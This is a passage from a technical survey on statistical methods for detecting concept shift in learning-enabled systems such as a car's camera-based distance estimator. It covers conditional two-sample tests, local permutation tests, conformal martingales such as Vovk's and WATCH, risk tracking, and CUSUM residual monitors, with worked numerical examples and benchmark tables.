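For high-dimensional data, Hu and Lei tried a version of the linear simulation with 500 inputs and a form of logistic regression that ignores most of them. The test kept false alarms near 5% over a wide range of settings. However, only five of the 500 inputs mattered, which makes the data much simpler than images, where information about distance is spread over many pixels.

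### Weighting before an ordinary test

Lee and colleagues use the density ratio more directly. If P(y|x) is the same in both sets, multiplying the density of the later pairs by r(x) = f₁(x)/f₂(x) gives the density of the earlier pairs. An engineer can therefore weight the later pairs by r and apply almost any ordinary two-sample test.

In the classifier version, a network learns to tell earlier pairs from weighted later ones. On separate data, the test computes A₁, the share of earlier pairs that the network recognises, and A₂, the average of r(x) over the later pairs, with zero for each pair it gets wrong. With no concept shift, A₁ + A₂ averages 1 for any classifier, if r is correct. Suppose the test uses 400 pairs from each set, A₁ is 0.55 and A₂ is 0.53, and the variances of the two terms are 0.25 and 0.45. The test statistic is

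√400 × (0.55 + 0.53 − 1) / √(0.25 + 0.45) = 1.9

which passes the 5% threshold of 1.645. The kernel version compares the average similarity of pairs within each set with the similarity between the sets, using the same weights.

Lee and colleagues compared 12 tests on simulated data with ten inputs. The table shows four of them at a sample size of 2,000. In the first case, truncating the inputs limits how much their distributions can differ. Shah and Peters' generalised covariance measure uses two regressions instead of density ratios.

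| Test | False alarms, truncated inputs | Detections, truncated inputs | False alarms, untruncated inputs | Detections, untruncated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Lei | 6.2% | 99.6% | 3.0% | 68.8% |
| Classifier | 6.4% | 99.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% |
| Kernel | 6.2% | 100% | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| Generalised covariance measure | 6.0% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 70.2% |

The classifier and kernel tests collapsed because, without truncation, a few later examples get very large weights and the rest count for almost nothing. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 1,000 weighted examples in this simulation carry as much information as about 18 unweighted ones. Hu and Lei's test lost less here, but it did worse than the classifier and kernel tests in another simulation with more variable outputs, so none of them is best in general.

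The weights are harder to estimate when there are more inputs. On diamond data with six inputs, most of these tests kept false alarms close to 5%. On superconductor data with 81 inputs, several tests raised too many false alarms when logistic regression was used to estimate the weights, and the classifier tests were among the worst. A more flexible form of logistic regression reduced this problem considerably. A camera image has thousands of pixels, and these experiments give no evidence that the weights would be accurate enough with that many inputs.

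The generalised covariance measure does not need the weights. One regression predicts y from x, another predicts from x which set the example belongs to, and the test checks whether their errors are correlated. The errors would be correlated if, for example, later stops were consistently longer than predicted. Shah and Peters show that, for the test to be valid, it is enough for the product of the two mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of examples. The test suits a learning-enabled component fairly well, because the component may already be a good regression of y on x.

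This test can fail because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In the proposed experiment with matched images, half of the true distances are 20 m longer than predicted and half are 20 m shorter. The average correlation is zero, so the test would miss a shift that makes every prediction wrong.

Zheng and colleagues propose another method for cases with many earlier examples and few later ones. They train a network on the earlier data to generate outputs for a given input, matching the spread of the true outputs as well as their average. They then split the later data in two, keep the true outputs in one half, and replace those in the other half with generated ones. Both halves have the same P(x), so an ordinary two-sample test on the pairs is again enough. For the braking system, the network would have to learn the whole distribution of true distances for each image, whereas the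 existing network gives a single estimate. With enough data, even small errors in the generator would also lead the test to report a false concept shift. According to *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026), such comparisons are still difficult when the conditioning variables are high-dimensional.

With enough data, a test will find real changes that are too small to matter. *Practically significant differences between conditional distribution functions* (2025) addresses this by testing whether the difference exceeds a threshold the user chooses. An engineer could use the method to ignore slight brake wear, but it assumes a particular form of relation and suits a few numerical inputs better than images.

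### Local permutation tests

A permutation test can also handle a continuous conditioning variable if it compares only examples with similar values. In Kim and colleagues' *local permutation test*, the engineer divides that variable into bins and reassigns examples to "before" and "after" only within each bin. The p-value is the share of these permutations that give a difference at least as large as the one in the original data.

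Fixed-width bins can cause false alarms because the mix of distances within a bin can change. Suppose one bin covers true distances from 30 to 40 m, and most of its earlier images were taken at 39 m and most of its later ones at 31 m. With the camera and vehicle assumed earlier, the car ahead is 31 pixels tall at 39 m and 39 pixels tall at 31 m. The test would raise an alarm although only the mix of distances has changed.

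Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, allow the bins to depend on the data, which can make them much narrower. In the simplest version, each bin holds only two examples. To test the braking system for label concept shift, an engineer would:

1. sort all labelled images, earlier and later together, by true distance,
2. pair each image with its neighbour in this order and keep the pairs that contain one earlier and one later image,
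3. let a classifier, trained on other data, bet on which image of each pair is the later one, and
4. count the correct bets.

If P(x|y) has not changed and the two distances are nearly equal, each bet has a probability of about one half of being right. With 60 mixed pairs, the probability of 40 or more correct bets is then about 0.7%, so 40 correct bets would be good evidence of a shift. The classifier can use the whole image. As in the test with finite labels, its quality affects only the test's power.

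The false-alarm guarantee is approximate, as the hardness theorem requires. Chen and colleagues prove bounds on how far the false-alarm rate can exceed its target, and the excess is small when the distributions barely change within a bin. They also show that using pairs instead of larger bins reduces power by at most a constant factor if those distributions vary smoothly. Neykov and colleagues calculate the best performance any test can achieve under such smoothness conditions. With one continuous conditioning variable and all other variables discrete, the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the sample size. Halving that difference takes about 5.7 times as much data, compared with four times in a standard test of an average.

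True distance is a single number, so close neighbours are easy to find. To test for concept shift with this method, the engineer would instead have to pair images that look alike. Splitting the range of each of 81 inputs in half gives more than 10^24 bins, nearly all of them empty. Pairing the nearest earlier and later images avoids empty bins, but the two images may still differ visibly, and their true distances may then differ even if the relation has not changed.

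### Independence, overlap and summaries of the image

These tests assume the examples are independent, so a safe approach is to use one image per drive, chosen at random. A set of 200 labelled examples then requires 200 drives. For the gearbox, the unit should be a separate recording rather than a 15-millisecond sample.

Tests that condition on the input also need the two sets of inputs to overlap. For example, the braking network's training images include no heavy rain, so there is no data on which distance a very rainy image used to imply, and a test cannot determine whether that relation has changed. In high dimensions, the overlap can disappear for trivial reasons. If a new camera adds a faint noise pattern to every image, a good classifier can separate the two sets almost perfectly, and the estimated density ratio becomes so extreme that the weighted tests no longer work.

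An engineer could replace the image with a short summary, such as the predicted distance f(x), to restore the overlap and make pairing practical. The test would then compare the true distances for images with the same prediction, so it would check for a change in P(y|f(x)) instead of P(y|x). In heavy rain, the component may predict 40 m for an image of a car at 30 m, and the test would raise an alarm even though the relation between image and distance has not changed. It could also miss a real concept shift if longer and shorter distances balance out among images with the same prediction. The test detects a change in how reliable the component's predictions are, whatever the cause.

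## How can a stream of labelled data be tested as it arrives?

When labelled examples arrive one at a time, engineers want to detect a shift as soon as possible. Sequential tests update their evidence after every example and can still limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. If there are only a few possible labels, such a test can target label concept shift alone. With continuous outputs, most monitors track the component's errors instead, and need further assumptions to distinguish concept shift from covariate shift. Consecutive video frames can cause false alarms in any of these tests.

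### Early methods: counting errors

The simplest approach is to compare each prediction with the true output and monitor the error rate. Two well-known detectors from the 2000s work this way. DDM (Drift Detection Method) computes the share of wrong predictions so far, p, and its standard error, s. It remembers the values p_min and s_min from the time when p + s was lowest, and raises an alarm when

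p + s ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

If the error rate jumps from 5% to 20% after 1,000 predictions, DDM takes about 100 more predictions to raise an alarm. If the jump comes after 10,000 predictions, it takes about 300, because DDM averages the new errors with a longer record of mostly correct predictions. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) reduces this delay by keeping only a window of recent errors. It compares the average error rates in the older and newer parts of the window and drops the older part if they differ too much.

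Both detectors respond to a concept shift that causes more errors, but they respond the same way to heavy rain. DDM's rule also does not limit the number of false alarms over a long run. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily on fresh data, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a similar problem with a standard confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. When they recomputed the bound as up to 1,000 observations arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

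Martingales solve this problem, and researchers applied them to labelled streams early on. In *On the Detection of Concept Changes in Time-Varying Data Stream*, Ho and Wechsler (2012) generated 100,000 random points and changed the labelling rule after every 1,000. The points always came from the same distribution, so these were pure concept shifts. A classifier scored how strange each labelled example was, and a martingale grew when the resulting p-values were small. Nearly all alarms were correct when the threshold limited the false-alarm probability to 1%, and about 80% were correct when the limit was 25%. The test missed more changes when they were gradual. It also responds to any departure from exchangeability, including a harmless change in how common each label is.

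### Ranking each example within its label

Vovk's label-conditional martingale avoids that last problem by ranking each new example only against earlier ones with the same label. It uses a conformity score α, which is the reverse of a nonconformity score, so a low value means that an example looks strange. The p-value of example n is

p_n = (#{i : y_i = y_n, α_i < α_n} + τ · #{i : y_i = y_n, α_i = α_n}) / #{i : y_i = y_n}

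Here # means "the number of", i runs from 1 to n, and τ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The new example counts as tied with itself.

Suppose a gearbox monitor has received five recordings of a healthy gearbox, with scores between 2.6 and 3.4, and four of one with a chipped tooth, with scores of 0.9, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.7. A new chipped-tooth recording scores 1.1, and τ is 0.5. Only one of the earlier chipped-tooth recordings scores lower, so the p-value is (1 + 0.5)/5 = 0.3. Ranking all ten recordings together would give (1 + 0.5)/10 = 0.15.

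In this example, chipped teeth always score lower than healthy gears. If chipped teeth became more common, the general ranking would produce many small p-values, and a gambler could profit from them even though chipped teeth still vibrate as before. Ranking within each label prevents this.

Vovk's p-values are independent and uniformly distributed if the data are *label-conditional exchangeable*, which means that rearranging the inputs among examples with the same label does not change the probability of the sequence. The labels can follow any pattern. In a handwritten English letter, for example, "u" almost always follows "q", so the characters are not independent, but the instances of "a" may still be exchangeable with each other. The hardness theorem for conditional tests does not rule out this test, because there are finitely many labels.

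For the braking network, an engineer would have to divide the true distances into bins. A change in the mix of distances within a bin could then cause a false alarm, as with fixed-width bins in a local permutation test.

Vovk notes that the conditioning variable can be any function of the example that takes finitely many values. An engineer could condition on both the label and a recorded weather category, so that a change in how often it rains would not cause an alarm. Conditioning on the input gives a test for concept shift when the inputs take only a few values. If a workshop always repeats the same three braking manoeuvres, it can rank each stopping distance against earlier ones from the same manoeuvre, treating longer distances as stranger. Worn brakes would produce a run of small p-values.

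### Splitting the evidence

A second martingale can test for changes in the labels. It gives all examples with the same label the same score, such as their average conformity, and ranks each new example among all the others. Vovk proves that if the data are exchangeable and the two martingales break ties with independent random numbers, the p-values from both are all independent and uniformly distributed. The product of the two martingales is therefore also a test martingale.

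If the first martingale has grown from 1 to 50 and the second from 1 to 4, their product is 200. Taking base-10 logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the total evidence is about 2.3, with 1.7 from the test of P(x|y) and 0.6 from the test of P(y).

The proof works backwards from the last example. Suppose someone knows which examples arrived but not their order. If the data are exchangeable, each example is equally likely to have come last, which makes the p-value for the last label uniform. Once that label is known, each example with that label is still equally likely to have come last. This makes the second p-value uniform too, whatever the first one was. The same argument then applies to the sequence without its last example, and so on back to the first.

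The first martingale remains fair however the labels change, so its growth is specific evidence of a change in P(x|y). The guarantee for the second holds only if nothing has changed, so its growth is less specific evidence of a change in P(y).

Vovk tested the method on the USPS dataset, 9,298 images of handwritten digits. The conformity score was the distance from an image to the nearest image of a different digit, divided by the distance to the nearest image of the same digit.

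| Martingale | Final value |
|---|---|
| General, from earlier work | Over 10^18 |
| Label-conditional, for P(x\|y) | About 10^10 |
| Label, for P(y) | Higher than the general martingale |
| Best product of the last two types | 5.16 × 10^43 |

If each digit had kept its appearance, the probability of a value of 10^10 would be at most one in ten billion. The label-conditional martingale started rising only in the last 2,007 images, which were originally a separate test set. This suggests that the digits in that set look different, perhaps because of different writers or scanning equipment.

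The best product used a simpler score for the label-conditional part, based only on the distance to the nearest image of the same digit. This score was more sensitive to changes in P(x|y). The exact values are somewhat optimistic, since Vovk chose the betting settings partly because they worked well on these data, and used the same random numbers for both martingales. The evidence is strong enough that neither choice seriously weakens it. But the experiment used ordinary images of digits, so it does not show how the method would perform on a physical system.

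*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) also uses a label-conditioned score in a conformal martingale to detect concept shift. It computes the score from a network's encoding of the input, which would be more practical for camera images than using distances between pixels.

### Tracking the risk with a guarantee

For continuous outputs, an engineer can go back to counting errors but use bounds that remain valid over time. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method tracks the *risk*, which is the average of a chosen loss:

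1. Use labelled data held out from training to compute an upper bound U on the normal risk.
2. After each new labelled example, compute a lower bound L_t on the risk in operation.
3. Raise an alarm if L_t > U + ε, where ε is the increase the engineer is willing to tolerate.

The lower bounds form a *confidence sequence*, which means that with a stated probability they are all correct, however often the engineer checks them. If the probability that U is wrong is at most 2.5%, and the probability that any of the lower bounds is wrong is also at most 2.5%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

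The loss must be bounded. For the braking network, it could be 1 if the estimated distance is wrong by more than 1 m and 0 otherwise. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas' simulations, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured risk with 1,000 held-out examples. With that gap, if the measured risk is 10% and the tolerance is 5 points, the alarm sounds when L_t exceeds 17.5%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested the method on distorted images of digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently trigger an alarm, but moving them within the image did, though people would probably find that change the least disruptive. These distortions changed the inputs, but the method should also detect a harmful concept shift because it uses the true outputs. It cannot tell which kind of shift raised the risk.

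The method allows the risk in operation to drift over time, provided the examples are independent. L_t then bounds the average risk since deployment, so the method has the same problem as DDM. Suppose the risk is 10% for 10,000 examples and then jumps to 50%. The average takes another 2,300 examples to reach 17.5%, and the alarm comes even later.

To avoid this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that starts a new test at every example and raises an alarm as soon as any test does. This guarantees only that the average run length, the mean number of examples before a false alarm, is at least 1/δ if each test has a false-alarm probability of δ. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives another method for detecting an increase in risk. Its expected delay is shorter when the increase is larger.

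### WATCH: separating concept shift from covariate shift

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two conformal martingales in parallel to identify why a component's errors have changed. The input martingale's nonconformity score is each input's distance to its nearest neighbour, and the error martingale's is the prediction error, |y − f(x)|.

At first, both are ordinary conformal martingales. If the input martingale passes a set level, WATCH begins to correct the error martingale for a covariate shift. Like Hu and Lei's test, it estimates the density ratio with a classifier. The p-value then becomes

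p = Σ w_i (1{v_i > v_new} + u · 1{v_i = v_new})

The sum covers the calibration examples and the new one. v_i is the error on example i, and w_i is that example's weight, which is proportional to the density ratio. 1{…} is 1 if the condition in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, and u is a random number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the calibration errors are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 m on dry images and 1.5 m on an image with light rain. A new image with light rain has an error of 1.2 m, and u is 0.5. Without weights, its p-value is (1 + 0.5)/5 = 0.3. If light rain has become more common, so that rainy images get five times the weight of dry ones, the p-value is (5 + 2.5)/13 = 0.58. The error is less unusual once the weights account for the extra rain.

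WATCH combines the two martingales as follows:

| Input martingale | Error martingale | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No shift detected |
| High | Low | Mild covariate shift, successfully corrected |
| High | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| Low | Alarm | Concept shift |

#### How fast it is

Prinster and colleagues simulated concept shifts in three datasets by changing the true outputs by an amount that depended on certain inputs. They compared WATCH with risk tracking. The table shows the average delay, in observations, over 200 runs. The first two delay columns are for methods with a false-alarm probability of at most 1% over the whole run, and the last two are for methods with an average run length of at least 20,000.

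| Dataset | WATCH | Risk tracking | WATCH with Shiryaev-Roberts | Risk tracking with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure (MEPS) | 115.8 | 536.6 | 102.1 | 111.3 |
| Bike sharing | 190.0 | 602.5 | 155.6 | 154.3 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 802.9 | 142.8 | 192.9 |

The *Shiryaev-Roberts procedure* is an alternative to CUSUM. At each observation, a new gambler starts with a capital of 1, and the procedure raises an alarm when the gamblers' total capital passes a threshold.

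WATCH detected shifts three to five times as fast as risk tracking under the stricter guarantee. Under the weaker one, it was about a quarter faster on the superconductor data, slightly faster on the medical data and no faster on the bike data. It also needed much less computing time. On the medical data, it took 0.73 seconds, compared with 82 for risk tracking.

The comparison somewhat favours WATCH because it had more information about each example. WATCH ranked the size of the error, while risk tracking used only whether the true value fell outside a 90% prediction interval.

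The weights help to avoid unnecessary alarms. When Prinster and colleagues shifted the medical data towards younger, better-educated patients, an ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm even though the prediction intervals still contained at least 90% of the true values. WATCH did not raise one. Without this shift in the inputs, the weights had nothing to correct and did not speed up detection, which took the ordinary martingale 114.8 observations.

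#### A corrected theorem

The fifth version of the paper corrects the main theorem. Earlier versions stated that weighted p-values are independent for any data distribution if the weights are correct. Prinster and colleagues found the mistake while using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to review the theory, and added a condition called *bag sufficiency*. It requires that, once the values of the earlier examples are known, the next example does not depend on their order.

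Their counterexample uses three results, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin tosses. If they differ, the third copies the second, and if they match, the third is a new toss. The third result thus depends on the order of the first two. Each p-value is uniformly distributed on its own, but the third depends on the second. Whenever the second p-value is below 0.5, a gambler can bet on the third and gain 8.3% on average, even though the weights are correct and nothing has changed. The martingale is no longer fair, so Ville's inequality does not apply.

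According to Prinster and colleagues, the correction does not affect their experiments, because their null hypothesis assumes independent observations. But it matters for a moving vehicle, because the order of the earlier distances helps predict the next one. If the last three distances were 40, 39 and 38 m, the car is probably approaching the obstacle and the next distance will probably be about 37 m, whereas if the same distances came in the reverse order, the obstacle is probably pulling away and the next will probably be about 41 m.

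The paper acknowledges another gap in the implementation. Once the correction for covariate shift begins, WATCH compares every new example with the same fixed calibration set, so the p-values are no longer independent. The guarantee then holds only if the calibration set is large enough to represent the true distribution of errors exactly, or if every example gets a fresh set. It also requires the density ratio to be correct.

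#### Silence from the input martingale

WATCH diagnoses a concept shift when the error martingale raises an alarm and the input martingale stays low. Prinster and colleagues say that a low input martingale suggests P(x) is unchanged, but it does not prove this.

Suppose a car's share of night driving rises from 10% to 30%, and its distance estimator is less accurate at night. Each night image still has close neighbours in the training data, so the input martingale may hardly respond. The errors increase, the error martingale raises an alarm, and WATCH reports a concept shift, although each image still implies the same distance. A covariate shift can also affect the errors so strongly that the error martingale reaches its threshold before the input martingale does.

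WATCH is likely to make the opposite mistake with label concept shift, which usually changes the inputs. The double-size vehicle would probably raise both martingales, so WATCH would report an extreme covariate shift. It is more likely to classify worn brakes correctly, because the speeds and pedal pressures may stay the same.

Prinster and colleagues tested the diagnosis on the medical data with a mild covariate shift, an extreme covariate shift and a concept shift. The averages over 200 runs followed the expected pattern in all three cases, but they do not show how often a single run would give the wrong diagnosis. None of these tests involved a physical system under control.

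### When the shift comes late

A test martingale's value falls while there is no shift, so it can be slow to respond when a shift comes late. Conformal martingales are also slowed because examples from after the shift join the reference set and make later ones look normal.

Suppose a monitor has 100 examples with a certain label, and after a shift every new example with that label looks stranger than all of them. The first new example gets a p-value below 0.01. By the 100th, the p-values are spread between 0 and 0.5. With the bet of 0.5/√p, the capital tends to shrink again after about 210 new examples, so if the alarm has not sounded by then, it may never sound.

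A fixed reference set avoids this, but the ranks then depend on each other. With a single reference score, a new score is equally likely to be above or below it. But if the first new score is above it, the next one is also above it with probability 2/3, because the first result suggests the reference score is low. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) derives the exact probability of each rank given the earlier ones, so the bets remain fair.

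*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) also uses a fixed reference set, and reduces each bet by a penalty that accounts for the set's limited size. It divides the starting capital of 1 among many gamblers, each of whom holds cash until a different start time, so that the one who starts just after the shift has lost nothing. Because the gamblers share this capital, Ville's inequality still applies to their total, unlike in the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, where every new gambler brings new money.

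The drawback is that each gambler starts with very little capital. The gambler who starts at observation 4,001 receives about 1/400,000 of the total, and has to multiply it by about 8 million to reach a threshold of 20 without the other gamblers' capital. But capital can grow exponentially after a shift, so the delay increases only with the logarithm of the shift time. Liu and colleagues prove that the delay must grow at least this fast for any method that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

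In simulations, the average of normally distributed scores shifted by one standard deviation. An earlier martingale with a fixed reference set took a median of 24 observations to detect the shift if it came at the start and 216 if it came after 4,000 observations. In the latter case, the new method detected 90% of shifts within 72 observations, while the earlier one needed 245. After 8,000 normal photographs, the new method took a median of 51 images to detect corrupted ones, compared with 245 for the earlier method.

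Liu and colleagues did not test their method on concept shift. When applied to photographs, the method monitored the uncertainty of a classifier's predictions. That uncertainty depends only on the inputs, so the method could not detect a pure concept shift. If true outputs were available, the same betting strategy could use prediction errors instead. It would then respond to concept shifts that change the errors, but also to covariate shifts that change them.

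### Why consecutive frames cause false alarms

Frames from a moving vehicle are not exchangeable even when no shift has occurred, because their order matters. Neighbouring frames share the same weather, background and vehicle ahead, so if one is unusual, the next probably is too.

Suppose an uncommon road sign stays in view for one second and 20 consecutive frames each get a p-value of 0.05. Such a run would be practically impossible if the frames were independent, but they all show the same sign. The martingale still applies the bet of 0.5/√p to each frame as if it were separate evidence. Each bet multiplies the capital by 2.24, so the capital grows almost 10-million-fold in one second.

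Ranking within labels does not solve this. It allows the distances to follow any pattern, but images of a car at the same distance must still be exchangeable with each other. Two images from one drive usually resemble each other more than they resemble images from other drives.

#### One observation per drive

As with the two-sample tests, the simplest solution is to use one random frame per drive. An engineer could also summarise each drive in a single score, such as its largest distance error. Drives are much closer to exchangeable than frames, although those on the same day may still share the weather. The delay would then be measured in drives, so the 116 observations in WATCH's fastest result with the stricter guarantee would mean 116 drives. A fleet could pool its drives to reach that number sooner, but this would not help in the few seconds before a crash.

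#### Windows of frames

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024) extends CODiT to sequences of any length. The method tests short windows of consecutive data for unusual changes over time, then combines the results from overlapping windows, using methods such as the harmonic mean, to limit false alarms for the whole sequence. It worked well on driving images and on walking patterns from force sensors in a medical system. But it uses only the inputs, so it has the same limits as other input-only monitors.

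#### Bets that allow for the past

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use true outputs and do not assume exchangeability. Their null hypothesis is that, given everything observed so far, the expected loss z_t of the next example is at most ε. The capital is

M_t = ∏ (1 + λ_i (z_i − ε))

where the product runs over the first t examples and λ_i is the size of the bet, which may depend on earlier losses. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 2, an error multiplies the capital by 2.8 and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.8. If the probability of an error is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair.

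The guarantee holds for dependent data, but the null hypothesis may be false for consecutive frames even when nothing has changed. Suppose 10% of frames have errors in the long run, but 90% of errors are followed by another. Right after an error, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 2.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 2.6, so the capital can pass the alarm threshold during an ordinary cluster of errors. Timans and colleagues' test would correctly detect that the risk is temporarily above 10%, but this is not evidence of a shift. Using one loss per drive would make the null hypothesis more realistic.

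#### Other models of order

Recent theory still often assumes independent observations, as *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) does for most of its results. Prinster and colleagues point to Vovk's more general 2003 framework, which replaces exchangeability with another model of how likely each order of the data is. One option is a type of Markov model, in which each observation depends directly only on the one before it. This is closer to how a car moves, but if the model is wrong, the martingale can grow even when no shift has occurred.

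## Can the system's physical response reveal the shift?

A physical system often supplies the true outputs that a monitor needs. If the monitor predicts how a car will respond to the brakes, it can check that prediction against the measured response a moment later. By accumulating the prediction errors, the monitor can detect worn brakes without human labels. The same method can expose some perception errors, but a large prediction error can have several causes.

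### The next state as the true output

Let s_t be the system's state at time t, such as a car's speed, and a_t the action, such as the pedal pressure. If x = (s_t, a_t) and y = s_{t+1}, the state one step later, then P(y|x) describes the system's dynamics, so it changes when the mass, friction or motor strength changes.

Suppose that at 20 m/s and a certain pedal pressure, a car decelerates at 6 m/s². After one frame of 50 milliseconds, its speed is 19.70 m/s. If wear reduces the braking force by a sixth, the car decelerates at 5 m/s² and its speed after one frame is 19.75 m/s. The same state and action now lead to a different next state, which is a concept shift. A load that increases the car's mass by 20% has the same effect, since 6/1.2 = 5.

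This does not contradict the proof about input-only monitors, because worn brakes change how one speed reading follows another. The monitor must also receive the actions as input. If the driver presses the brake pedal harder to compensate for the wear, the speeds look normal, and only the combination of speed and pedal pressure reveals the change.

Whether such a change counts as a concept shift depends on what the state includes. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (Murillo-González and Liu, 2025) describes a ground robot that takes the same action from what appears to be the same state but moves differently because the terrain has changed. The paper lists tyre wear, shifting loads and weakening motors as other hidden causes. If a sensor measured the terrain and x included it, the move to new terrain would be a covariate shift instead.

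### Accumulating the prediction errors

The *residual* is the difference between the measured and predicted responses. A residual monitor subtracts the residual's normal average, divides by its normal standard deviation and adds up the results with a CUSUM. An allowance of k = 0.5 and a threshold of h = 5 are common choices for detecting a shift of one standard deviation.

In the braking example, the monitor could predict the deceleration and compare it with the accelerometer reading. If the accelerometer's error has a standard deviation of 1 m/s², worn brakes that give 5 instead of 6 m/s² shift the residual by one standard deviation. Each frame then adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the sum on average, so the sum should reach 5 in about ten frames. Before the shift, each frame subtracts 0.5 on average, which keeps the sum near zero.

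SAS, a statistics software company, publishes exact figures for independent, normally distributed residuals. The average detection delay is 10.38 steps. A two-sided monitor, which runs one sum for too little braking and another for too much, has a false alarm every 465 steps on average. A monitor that checks only for too little braking has one every 931 steps on average.

An approximation that Bourazas (2026) gives in *Statistical Process Control* confirms these figures. For a one-sided monitor, the average time between false alarms is

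(e^b − b − 1) / (2k²), where b = 2k(h + 1.166)

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, b is 6.166 and one sum raises a false alarm every 938 steps on average. Two such sums together raise one every 469 steps. Replacing k with k − 1 = −0.5 gives a delay of 10.3 steps for a shift of one standard deviation.

*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, part of an online textbook, compares this monitor with a simpler one that raises an alarm when a single residual is more than three standard deviations from normal.

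| Monitor | Steps between false alarms | Delay, shift of 1 standard deviation | Delay, shift of 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single residual | 370 | 43.9 | 2.0 |
| Two-sided CUSUM | 465 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| Two-sided CUSUM, each sum starting halfway to the threshold | 430 | 6.4 | 1.5 |

The CUSUM detects small shifts much faster. Starting its sums halfway to the threshold helps most if the fault is already present when monitoring begins, for example after a faulty repair.

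These settings come from factory quality control, where a step might be one batch of products. At 20 frames per second, 465 steps last only 23 seconds. Reducing false alarms to one per 100 hours of braking requires a threshold of about 14.6, according to the approximation. This raises the delay to about 30 frames, or 1.5 seconds. The wear can still be detected within a single stop, since braking from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² takes four seconds.

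### Checking a camera against a speed sensor

The correct output for the camera network is the actual distance to the obstacle, which the car does not measure directly. But if the obstacle is stationary, the car's speed determines how fast that distance should fall. The following example is an illustration, not a published experiment.

A car approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s, so the distance falls by 0.5 m per 50-millisecond frame. If the network reports half the true distance, as it might for a double-size vehicle, its estimates fall by only 0.25 m per frame. The residual is

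r_t = v_t Δt − (d̂_t − d̂_{t+1})

where v_t is the measured speed, Δt the time between frames and d̂_t the estimated distance. Here r_t is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 m. No single image has to look unusual, because the evidence comes from comparing the change between images with the speed.

One frame is rarely enough to reveal the shift. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.56 m, the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.79 m, about three times the residual. After one second, however, the car has travelled 10 m and the estimate has fallen by only 5 m, a discrepancy of more than six standard deviations.

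This check has several blind spots:

- If the network reports every distance as 5 m too long, the estimates still fall by 0.5 m per frame and the residual is zero.
- If the obstacle is a vehicle moving away at 5 m/s, the true distance falls by only 0.25 m per frame. The monitor would need another measurement, such as relative speed from radar, to avoid a false alarm.
- When the car is stationary, correct and halved distances both stay constant, so the check provides no information.

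### Tests in simulation

In an early benchmark, changed dynamics appeared harder to detect than faulty sensors. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) disturbed each of seven simulated systems at a random moment, including a cart that balances a pole and a four-legged robot. Some disturbances affected the sensors, such as added noise, and others affected the dynamics, such as wind or weaker motors. Several models predicted each observation from earlier ones, and a CUSUM accumulated the prediction errors.

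Averaged over the prediction models, the AUROC ranged across systems from 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults, but only from 0.77 to 0.83 for changed dynamics. The changed dynamics also tended to harm the controllers' performance more. Detection delays averaged about five to seven steps, but the monitors also raised alarms at 9% to 18% of normal time points. At that rate, a false alarm would often come within ten steps, so the short delays are weak evidence of detection.

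Later experiments also gave the prediction model the actions. In *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?*, Barak Or (2026) edited either the positions or the commands in recordings of a pusher moving across a table. A score based on the residuals had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.592 for a score based only on the positions. Editing only the commands leaves the positions unchanged, so the position score cannot respond to those edits. Or acknowledges that such edits favour residuals by design.

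*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes a harder test, using a simulated spacecraft that can fire one of three engines or none as it lands. It compares eight detectors on nine disturbances, with 20 runs each. Each disturbance started at step 166 of a run of up to 500 steps. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for six of the disturbances.

| Disturbance | Best detector | AUROC | Average delay (steps) |
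|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Statistics of recent readings | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Engine stuck on one command | Density of visited states | 0.919 | 45 |
| Dynamics changed at every step | Transition model | 0.927 | 297 |
| Dynamics changed gradually | Transition model | 0.869 | 326 |
| Readings arrive late | Transition model | 0.697 | 323 |
| Dynamics changed only when the main engine fires | Transition model | 0.636 | 334 |

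The transition model is a group of networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. Its score is the smallest error among many sampled predictions. Its detection delays are long because its alarm threshold was the highest score on normal validation data. A better threshold might make detection much faster.

When the disturbance applied only while the main engine fired, the transition model never raised an alarm. Its AUROC of 0.636 was close to chance, but that score may understate how well the model detects the affected steps. The benchmark labels every step after the disturbance begins as abnormal, including those when the main engine is off. If the main engine fired in 27% of these steps, a detector that identified them perfectly and did no better than chance on the rest would score about 0.64. Mittag and colleagues don't report how often the engine fired.

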